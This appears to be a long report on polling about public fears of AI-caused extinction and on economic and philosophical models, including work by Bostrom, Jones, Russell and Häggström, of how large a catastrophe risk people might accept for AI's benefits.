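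People who fear an AI catastrophe may be thinking of humans misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so.

Questions about extinction can also put the idea into people's heads. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich similarly objected that many questions in AI Impacts' survey of researchers presupposed an existential risk. YouGov redesigned one of its polls to avoid the problem. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, alongside eight other possible causes, and then asked how concerned people were only if they had not called it impossible.

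A still cleaner method is to ask about extinction without mentioning AI. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. About 9 percent named AI, while 58 percent named climate change and 42 percent named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The survey came two years before the warnings of September 2026, and more people would presumably name AI today. Still, the result suggests that many people who express concern when a pollster raises AI would not have raised it themselves.

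### Signs of tolerance

In a survey of 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 25 percent of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. They made up more than nine in ten of those who said extinction was likely.

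Those voters' answers don't show that they have decided AI is worth the risk, even if, taken at face value, they suggest tolerance of an enormous one, as the magazine's title roughly implies. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's political data director, offers a better explanation, which is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Voters may also doubt that any politician can do anything about it. AP-NORC found that 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI. Some respondents also probably ticked "likely" without fully believing it.

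Priorities can also shift quickly. By late September, 71 percent of Americans said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). But preferring such a candidate is easier than ranking AI above the cost of living, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much priorities changed.

Better evidence of tolerance comes from an October 2025 University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). About 36 percent agreed with the statement "Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create artificial intelligence", 34 percent disagreed and 31 percent did neither. Only 27 percent agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its potential benefits, and half disagreed.

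So a sizeable minority thinks that holding back on AI would be a moral failure, which is close to Dario Amodei's argument about the diseases AI might cure. But the Wisconsin researchers had told respondents that AI included self-driving cars, photo apps that recognise faces and programs that recommend films. Someone could think it irresponsible not to create those and still reject superintelligence if it carried a 1 percent risk of extinction. The researchers also asked the question before the incidents and warnings of 2026.

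### Caution against speed

Other pollsters have asked people to choose between a cautious option and a bolder one. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between careful development and staying ahead of countries like China. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) covers a Harris poll about whether companies should risk mistakes for faster breakthroughs. Gallup asked about the government's rules for AI safety and data security, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on a choice between strict and minimal regulation. In 2024, TIME described a poll in which the cautious option was to use America's advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system. The table lists these questions with Public First's, in order of support for the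 bolder option.

| Bolder option | Chose it | Chose the cautious option |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer safety rules (Gallup) | 9% | 80% |
| Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News) | About 20% | About 80% |
| Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China (2024 poll) | 23% | 50% |
| Develop AI quickly to speed breakthroughs, even with mistakes (Harris) | 23% | 77% |
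| Regulate minimally to promote innovation (Rutgers) | 25% | 59% |
| Keep developing AI because of its significant benefits (Public First) | 31% | 48% |

Support for the bolder option is lowest when the poll wording makes clear that it means weaker safety rules, and highest when the wording describes benefits and no downsides. This is roughly what one would expect if people were weighing risks against benefits, but the polls differ in too many other ways to prove that they were.

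About a fifth of respondents choose speed when the reason given is national advantage. AP-NORC's result shows that many more want the US to compete with China, so a good number of people seem to want to compete without being less careful. Questions about staying ahead also assume that the US is ahead, which few people believe. In June 2026, only 12 percent of US adults thought that the US was more advanced than China in developing AI, and 36 percent thought the reverse, according to Pew Research Center (2026). People who believe the US is already behind may not think it can "stay ahead".

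Campaign groups have paid for some of this polling. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious path for AI, ran the 2024 poll. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86 percent of whom wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reports that over two-thirds supported the bill's pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence.

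These sponsors have an interest in finding a cautious public, and they choose the questions. Pollsters with no such interest also find caution, so the public probably is cautious, but the exact percentages are less reliable. In mid-2023, two polls tested the same sentence, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 percent of voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 59 percent of US adults agreed.

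### Asking for a percentage

The Rethink Priorities poll also asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26 percent and the median was 15 percent, but the most common answer was about 1 percent, and an estimated 13 percent of adults would say exactly zero. A news story could accurately lead with any of these figures, and readers would get a different impression of public opinion depending on which one it used.

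The form of the question mattered even more. Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had offered verbal options instead of percentages, and 66 percent of adults chose "not at all likely" for extinction. Many people who consider extinction not at all likely will probably still write down 5, 10 or 15 percent when asked for a figure. That seems more likely than so many people changing their minds by June, because their general worry about AI had hardly risen. Rethink Priorities warns that people who give a probability may not understand what it implies.

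Small risks are especially hard to record. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) has people rate the chance that AI leads to extinction in the next decade or two on a slider that starts at zero and moves in steps of one percentage point. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 must answer either 0 or 1%, which is ten times what they believe. This matters for risk thresholds because a person could reasonably accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction but refuse a 1 in 100 chance, and the slider would show the two at most one step apart.

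### Where the public and the builders differ

The public's median estimate of 15 percent is three times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave AI Impacts, though the questions covered different periods and outcomes. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* found that registered US voters thought AI's risks were more likely and more harmful than AI experts did, and wanted slower development. Higher estimates of the risk therefore seem to be part of the reason the public is more cautious than the field as a whole.

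The company leaders who have put a number on the risk are more worried than the typical researcher, so a higher estimate cannot explain why a member of the public would be more cautious than Amodei.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a public Harvard event about AI risk answered nearly the same question as the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and gave an average probability of about 50 percent, roughly three times the researchers' average. People who attend such an event are not typical. In 2024, only about 40 percent of surveyed Harvard undergraduates agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

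AI experts and the public differ more clearly in the benefits they expect from AI. In a comparison Pew published in 2025, 56 percent of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the US over the next twenty years, against 17 percent of the public. About three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with about a quarter of the public. In a separate Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, only 19 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy, and 17 percent expected a positive effect on mental health.

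People may value these benefits but doubt that they will arrive. In a survey of 2,000 US adults published in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as skilled experts, and 70 percent said the same of faster economic growth (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). If developers could convince people that such benefits were coming, the gap in attitudes to AI might narrow even if nobody's appetite for risk changed.

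Distrust is even more common. Seventy-four percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 percent had a lot. Distrust can affect every other answer, because a person who thinks the leaders are careless will expect more danger, and one who thinks they are greedy will expect a smaller share of the benefits. People can distrust the leaders and still think their warnings are sincere. About half of Public First's respondents thought AI leaders were sincere in saying AI could kill humanity, while 26 percent thought it was marketing.

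Bryson Gillette's survey comes closest to comparing appetites for risk. Fifty-two percent of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, compared with 39 percent of technology workers in general. The difference could reflect a greater appetite for risk, or it could mean that AI workers expect less danger, expect more benefit or have more to gain. The option they supported most was heavily regulated development, which means that many must have supported both. They were presumably a small part of the sample of 2,000, and few of them can have worked at a frontier developer.

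Knowledge of the technology doesn't explain people's answers in any simple way. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI systems could already do. Among those who scored highest, 79 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48 percent of the lowest scorers. By contrast, people who described themselves as advanced or expert were unusually favourable to unrestricted development.

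In answer to the same question, 23 percent of all respondents called possible extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI, and between 22 and 24 percent said the same of every other risk on the list. Some of the 23 percent probably meant that extinction would be bad, and others may have thought it too unlikely to count. The survey can't separate either group from people who would knowingly accept the risk.

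People who disagree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority more often doubt the danger than accept it for the benefits. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons such people gave in their own words. Thirty-six percent said other problems were more important, 23.4 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 8.8 percent mentioned benefits.

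In September 2026, the public and some company leaders were closer on the pace of AI development than their other differences would suggest. Most people in Quinnipiac's poll chose slowing down, which Amodei had also asked for that month. The polls are good evidence that the public expects less from AI and distrusts the people building it, but it is still unknown whether the public would refuse a gamble that those builders would take at the same odds and for the same reward.

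### How to measure the difference

Researchers could measure how much AI risk the public will accept by offering everyone the same hypothetical gamble. For example, they could ask whether an AI project should go ahead if it would cure most major diseases within ten years but had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. They would tell respondents to assume that if nobody builds it, medicine will keep improving at its present rate and no other country or company will build anything similar.

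If a respondent accepts a 1 percent chance of extinction, the researchers raise it to 2 percent, then 5, and so on until the answer changes. If the respondent refuses, they lower it to 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10,000. Someone who accepts 1 percent and refuses 2 has a threshold between them. Different respondents should start at different odds, because the first number people see tends to influence their later answers. Pictures of a hundred or a thousand people, with some coloured in, would help those who find small probabilities hard to compare. The researchers would also need to accept "never, at any odds" as an answer.

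Researchers should then change one feature at a time. They could replace the cures with a doubling of everyone's income, or state that a less careful rival will build the system anyway at a 5 percent risk. One version should put only the respondent in danger but still give everyone the same cures. A person who accepts a 5 percent risk to themselves but only a 0.1 percent risk to the world is willing to take risks but reluctant to impose them on others. A standard questionnaire about skydiving or investments would not measure that reluctance.

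Researchers should offer the same gambles to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier developers, including the executives who decide what to build. A university would have to run the study and guarantee anonymity, since few employees would tell their employer they would accept a one in ten chance of human extinction. The companies would need to encourage everyone to take part, because the result would be useless if only worried or only enthusiastic employees replied. Comparing the staff with engineers at other firms, matched for age, sex and income, would show whether any difference came from working at a frontier developer or from being young, male and well paid.

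The samples need not be huge. The number of people required in each group to detect a difference between two proportions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If half the public and 60 percent of developers' staff would accept a given gamble, surveying about 385 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 would require about four times as many people.

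Polls on acceptable AI risk should include several countries. Nearly all the existing ones cover the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population and most of the frontier developers. People in Nigeria, India or Brazil would share the danger of extinction but might expect less of the money from AI. Those who lack good medical care might accept more risk for a cure than Americans do, or they might doubt that the cure would reach them.

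That doubt is a problem for the study. Respondents who distrust AI companies may read "1 percent" and assume the odds are really 20 percent, or that only the rich will receive the cures. They would then refuse the gamble because they disbelieved its terms, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that they had low thresholds. After each answer, the study should therefore ask what odds and benefits the person had in mind. It should also ask for their estimate of the real risk from AI, so that researchers can check whether people who want development to stop are those whose estimate exceeds their own threshold.

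## How an acceptable probability of catastrophe is calculated

A survey could find the risk thresholds that people actually have. One can also calculate a threshold from what a person wants and what they expect AI to deliver. The figures people have stated or derived range from 1 in a billion a year to 97 percent. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can still have very different thresholds, mostly because they differ on how much they value extra years of life, whether they think waiting is an option, and whether they count people who haven't been born.

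### Two stated thresholds

Scott Aaronson reached his figure of 2 percent by introspection. He wrote that he wanted language models to exist mainly out of curiosity. He reasoned that a model smart enough to be terrifying should also be able to prove theorems that people can't, and he imagined it settling the Riemann hypothesis and the P versus NP problem, or explaining consciousness. He would turn down the answers if everyone were going to die right afterwards, but he might accept a 2 percent chance of that.

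Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2 percent limit for his estimate of the risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he replied that he had never said so, but then estimated a probability of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. That would put him right at his limit if curiosity were the only benefit. But he thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, which he believed faced a much higher than 2 percent chance of catastrophe this century even leaving AI aside. So he favoured continuing, with "extreme caution". He also often thinks about the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 80s, who were sure they were choosing safety but, in his view, left the world burning more fossil fuel.

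Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, would allow far less risk. In December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and the like, and that the human race would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he derives a similar limit by comparison with nuclear power. If 1 in 10 million a year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown, he argues, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

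Evan Hubinger's estimate works out to roughly 1 percent a year, a million times Russell's higher figure of 1 in 100 million. Aaronson's 2 percent is a total rather than an annual rate. At 1 in 100 million a year, humanity would take about two million years to accumulate that much risk.

Russell makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for meltdowns. If anything, this is lenient, because even a terrible meltdown would kill only a tiny fraction of the world's eight billion people. The weakness of his calculation is that it ignores benefits. An extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year amounts to 80 expected deaths annually, while about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Regulators can hold a reactor to a very strict limit partly because there are other ways to make electricity. If AI could prevent a good share of those daily deaths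 and nothing else could, Russell's limit would be much too strict for anyone simply counting lives.

### Counting years of life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, starts from the deaths that already happen every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who exist now, and asks when launching superintelligence would lengthen their lives.

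The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom supposes, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faced that risk indefinitely would live about 1,400 more years on average. Let $x$ be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

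$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 0.97$$

With a 97 percent risk of death, people would have a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years, which averages out to 42 years. That is slightly more than the 40 years they would otherwise have.

The limit depends heavily on how large the benefit of success would be. If success brought only 60 years of life instead of 40, the limit would be $1 - 40/60$, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 percent.

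The acceptable probability of catastrophe also varies from person to person. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everybody's life. Someone with 10 years left could accept a risk of up to about 67 percent without lowering their life expectancy, while someone with 60 years left could accept only 25 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

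Bostrom has told critics that the calculation shows only when launching increases life expectancy, and that it leaves out a great deal, including how the gains are distributed. He does not offer 97 percent as an acceptable risk. The calculation also leaves out future generations and any fate worse than death. It allows only two choices, launching now or never, and assumes that every successful launch brings the full 1,400 years.

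The limit remains high even if the last assumption is relaxed. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a 10 percent chance of delivering 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves people with their 40. The average is then 176 years, and the limit is still 77 percent. Even a small chance of 1,400 years makes up most of the average, so the result depends heavily on whether anyone really values 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40.

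### When extra years are worth less

Most people probably don't value every extra year of life equally. Ten more years would mean much more to someone who expects to live another 30 than to someone who expects to live another 1,390. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. It makes people cautious about gambles, because each year they could lose is worth more to them than each year they could win.

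A simple way to represent it is to give a life of $L$ more years the value $L^{1-g}$. If $g$ is zero, every year counts equally. As $g$ rises towards 1, extra years add less and less. The highest acceptable risk becomes

$$x = 1-\left(\frac{40}{1400}\right)^{1-g}$$

The figures below, which are not Bostrom's own results, come from putting his two lifespans into this formula, with future years counting as much as present ones.

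| $g$ | Value of 1,400 years compared with 40 | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 times | 97% |
| 0.26 | 14 times | 93% |
| 0.5 | 5.9 times | 83% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 times | 30% |
| 0.99 | 1.04 times | 3.5% |

Everyone in the table expects the same thing from AI and faces the same alternative. They differ only in their appetite for risk, so the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept ranges from 97 percent down to 3.5 percent.

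Bostrom takes his middle value for $g$, 0.26, from health economics research on how people value longer lives. He remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Someone with a $g$ of 0.26 would refuse that toss but accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death for the same reward. The value seems low, because it's hard to believe many people would take that risk. Someone who would risk no more than 10 percent for a doubling has a $g$ of about 0.85, and would accept at most a 42 percent risk for the 1,400 years. Someone who would risk only 1 percent for a doubling has a $g$ of nearly 0.99, and would accept at most 5 percent for the 1,400 years.

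The health studies presumably dealt with ordinary lifespans, so they may be a poor guide to how people would value a millennium. The acceptable probability of catastrophe falls further if a successful launch might not deliver the 1,400 years. When $g$ is 0.9, the limit is 30 percent if a successful launch is certain to deliver them, but 4 percent if it has only a 10 percent chance of doing so.

Some people hold a more extreme view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", that life is worth having up to about seventy and years beyond that add little. On this view, the prospect of a much longer life can't justify much risk, although the prospect of a better one still could. Bostrom thinks people find old age unappealing because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, all of which he expects superintelligence to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than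 two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it concerns a year they already expected to have. A person can be unwilling to give up that year and also unwilling to risk it for a thousand more.

### When waiting is an option

The limit of 97 percent applies only if the alternative is never to build superintelligence. If safety research is making progress, people could launch it later at a lower risk, but some of them will die before then.

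Bostrom works out when the wait stops being worthwhile. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1 in 40, and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. Safety research shrinks the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate $r$. With every year of life counting equally, his formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, $r$ is about 0.105 and $p^*$ is 19 percent. Once the risk has fallen to 19 percent, another year of research would reduce it by about 2 percentage points. But the wait would also mean that about 2 percent of the population died before they could enjoy the benefits, so there is nothing more to gain by waiting. From a starting risk of 50 percent, it would take a little over nine years to reach 19 percent.

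The option to wait lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to 19 percent, even if people value their lives the same. With faster research that halves the risk every year, people should wait until it falls to about 3 percent. With slower research that cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, they should launch at 69 percent, because too many of them would die waiting for an improvement.

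Throughout his results, Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon completes the safety work and slow progress isn't worth waiting for. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest delays, which usually last less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high.

Better medicine would also lower the launch threshold. If ordinary research, without superintelligence, found treatments that gave people 200 more years on average, waiting would be much less deadly. With safety improving by 10 percent a year, the formula would then give a threshold of about 4 percent instead of 19. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably. But he treats them mainly as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely they are, which is a serious gap because his argument depends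 on people dying without AI.

Many people also care less about the distant future than about the next few years, even when they expect to be there for it. With Bostrom's figures and $g$ at zero, discounting future years by 3 percent annually lowers the limit for a choice between now and never from 97 percent to 44, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. When waiting is possible, discounting lowers the threshold only from 19 percent to 15. Bostrom points out that discounting can have the opposite effect if life after a successful launch would be far better as well as longer, since impatient people then want to reach it sooner.

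In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, then slows as they run out of easy problems. The best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests also help, because people can launch early if a system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. But he assumes the burst of progress, and if it didn't come, rushing to finish the system would have used up time for nothing. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to less scrupulous developers, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

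### Money and longer lives

Bostrom's prize is mostly time. The Stanford economist Charles Jones started with money. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10, with a one-off chance of killing everyone when people first put it to use. He then calculates the highest chance worth taking. (A journal published the paper in 2024.)

Jones's answer depends on gamma, a number that represents how quickly extra money loses its value. When gamma is 1, every doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount of well-being, so there is always more to gain. When gamma is 2 or 3, well-being cannot rise above a certain level, however much a person spends. Jones also considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich overnight, and one that halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

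| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones calculates that infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. Using American data, he values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person spends in a year. With a gamma of 2, this implies that the average American already enjoys six-sevenths of the greatest well-being that money can provide. Infinite wealth would add the missing seventh, which on its own would justify a risk of about 14 percent. But after discounting the future, ordinary growth would make up half of that shortfall anyway, which reduces the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

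Longer lives have a much greater effect, raising the limit for a fast-growing economy from 4.9 percent to 29 percent when gamma is 2. Jones says lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", since both concern whether people are alive. In his model, extra money brings diminishing returns, but a second century of life counts as much as the first, apart from discounting. Someone who valued the second century less, like the people with a high $g$, would have a limit between 4.9 and 29 percent.

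For people who are already comfortable, faster growth is a weak reason to accept a risk of 10 or 20 percent, so the case for accepting it depends on medical advances. Dario Amodei's 25 percent was probably not an estimate of the chance of extinction. If it had been, then with a gamma of 2 it would be five times the risk that growth alone could justify in Jones's model, but just within the limit if AI also doubled the human lifespan. Poorer people have more to gain from extra money, so Jones expects them to accept larger risks for it.

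### Risks that add up

A one-off limit is only useful for a risk that is taken once. Jones has a second model in which each year of using AI raises incomes by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of ending the world. People can stop using AI at any time and keep their gains.

Since a year of life is worth six times a year's spending, a 1 percent risk is as bad as losing 6 percent of spending. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should start. As they get richer, they value their lives more, and eventually the same risk is no longer worth taking. With a gamma of 1, that happens after 40 years, when incomes are 55 times higher and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. With a gamma of 2, it happens after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk were 2 percent, it would be as bad as losing 12 percent of spending from the outset,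 and people should never start.

AI companies release models one at a time, so if they applied a Faust parameter separately to each one, the risks would add up, as Häggström warns. With an independent 2 percent risk per release, humanity's chance of survival would fall below one half by the 35th release and to 13 percent by the hundredth, although no decision-maker ever accepted a risk above 2 percent.

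The risks from successive releases may not be independent. If there were a 2 percent chance that all AI models of a certain kind are deadly and a 98 percent chance that none are, the first release would show which is true, and the total risk would stay at 2 percent no matter how many releases followed. Surviving earlier releases is therefore some evidence that the next one is safe. It is weaker evidence when the next model is much more capable, because the danger may appear only at a level of ability that no earlier model had.

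Repetition also changes the benefit that a developer should weigh against the risk. A person might accept a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in exchange for every benefit AI could ever bring. But one new model adds only its improvement over the last, which may be a few months' progress. The threshold for that model should therefore be lower, and would usually be far below 2 percent.

Stating a limit per year, as Russell does, makes it easier to see how the risk accumulates. The chance of extinction passes one half after 69 years at 1 percent a year, and after 69 million years at 1 in 100 million a year.

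### When future generations count

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Häggström shows how much including those future people can raise the number of expected deaths. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Bostrom once estimated, on what Häggström calls conservative assumptions, that the Earth could be home to 10 million billion future people. If they all count, the same chance amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers and thinks the threat to people alive today is a good enough reason to act.

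An earlier and simpler model, which Bostrom cites, brings in the future without counting future people. Its only aim is for humanity to reach a safe and flourishing future, whoever is alive to see it. Superintelligence, if it works, would protect humanity from every other threat. Waiting makes it safer, but leaves humanity exposed to those threats in the meantime. Let $\lambda$ be the yearly chance that something else causes extinction, and $r$ the rate at which the risk from deployment falls. Humanity's chances are best if it deploys once that risk has dropped to

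$$p^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+r}$$

If other threats have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and the deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable deployment risk is about 1 percent.

The formula is nearly the same as Bostrom's, which gave 19 percent at the same rate of safety progress, but the two differ in what people lose by waiting. Each year of waiting carries a 2.5 percent chance of death for an average person alive today, but only a 0.1 percent chance of extinction for humanity, because others take the place of individuals who die. Someone who cares only about people alive now therefore has far more reason to hurry than someone who cares only about whether humanity survives.

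The same reasoning applies to governments and companies that put their own survival first. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed in a war, and believes superintelligence would protect it, would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to about 9 percent. Sharing safety research could then backfire. If a new technique cut the risk from 15 percent to 8 percent, that government might launch immediately, while more cautious people would have kept working until the risk was near 1 percent.

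Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable probability of catastrophe. In the version where AI brings infinite wealth, Jones tries a lower discount rate, which makes later generations count for more. With a gamma of 2 and no change in lifespans, the limit falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, because losing the future counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer.

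This result depends on Jones's assumption that if people turn AI down now, their descendants will never get its medical benefits. If people could wait fifty years and launch at a much lower risk, nearly all future generations would still live longer, and only those who died during the wait would miss out. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while safety work can still reduce the risk. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

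Counting only living people's years also implies that a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. Bostrom allows for this in a footnote, saying that the probability of doom could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, yet it is arguably better, since the survivors could have children and rebuild. When a reader put this to him, Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same. That may explain why the second option sounds worse, but it doesn't make the first one good. Jones treats the two kinds of risk as equivalent in his model, and says that people who see extinction as worse might want lower limits than his.

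### Whether people want what the models assume

All these limits depend on what people care about. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis assumes people care almost only about their own well-being. He writes that if you asked the average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd and wouldn't answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

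Häggström is guessing, since nobody seems to have run that survey. People might also scoff because they don't believe anyone could live to 1,000, rather than because they would refuse the gamble. But if he is right, and the average person would refuse a 1 percent risk even if the 1,400 years were certain, their $g$ would have to be above 0.997, compared with Bostrom's 0.26. More likely, they care about things that a count of their own years leaves out, such as their children growing up or the world carrying on after them.

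Häggström calls it paternalistic to defend the model by saying that such people are confused and would want the gamble if they thought it through. He accepts some forms of paternalism, but not one that imposes a 95 percent risk of killing everyone for a chance at very long lives.

Bostrom considers people's concern for each other. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have longer to live without AI, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. That may be true among people alive today, but it leaves out concern for future generations, which Häggström says he has.

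Bostrom has answered similar objections from other readers. He says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, and that he studied it because it may form part of a more plausible, mixed view. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He is probably right about governments, but many views fall between those two. For example, people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still mind very much if there are none.

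Even a modest concern for later generations changes the result. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and safety improving by 10 percent a year, people who think only of their own life expectancy should launch after about nine years, at a 19 percent risk of extinction. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about ten years longer, and the risk would fall to 6 percent.

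## Why people who build AI may accept more risk than others

Nobody knows whether the staff of frontier developers have a greater appetite for risk than the general public, because nobody has offered both groups the same gamble, but there are several reasons to suspect they do. People who can't tolerate the danger may stay away from these companies. Those who work there may have more to gain, want different things from the future, trust their own abilities more, or belong to groups that take more risks in general.

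There is little evidence from inside the companies. A few frontier staff have told interviewers what they expect from AI, and more than a thousand have signed a public letter. Together, these give some idea of who joins and who stays. Staff stand to gain shares, but nobody has measured how much that affects the risks they would take. Evidence about their values comes from remarks by individuals. The research on confidence and gender covers other groups, mainly startup founders, AI experts in general and the public.

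### Who joins and who leaves

Suppose an AI company offers jobs to a hundred engineers who all put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, but whose risk thresholds are spread evenly between zero and 20 percent. The fifty with thresholds below 10 percent refuse, and the other fifty accept. The average threshold is 10 percent among the original hundred but 15 percent among the staff, even though nobody has changed their mind.

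Real engineers also disagree about how large the danger is. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 1 percent will still join an AI company if they think the risk is one in a million. A company can therefore end up with people who tolerate danger, people who see almost none, or a mixture.

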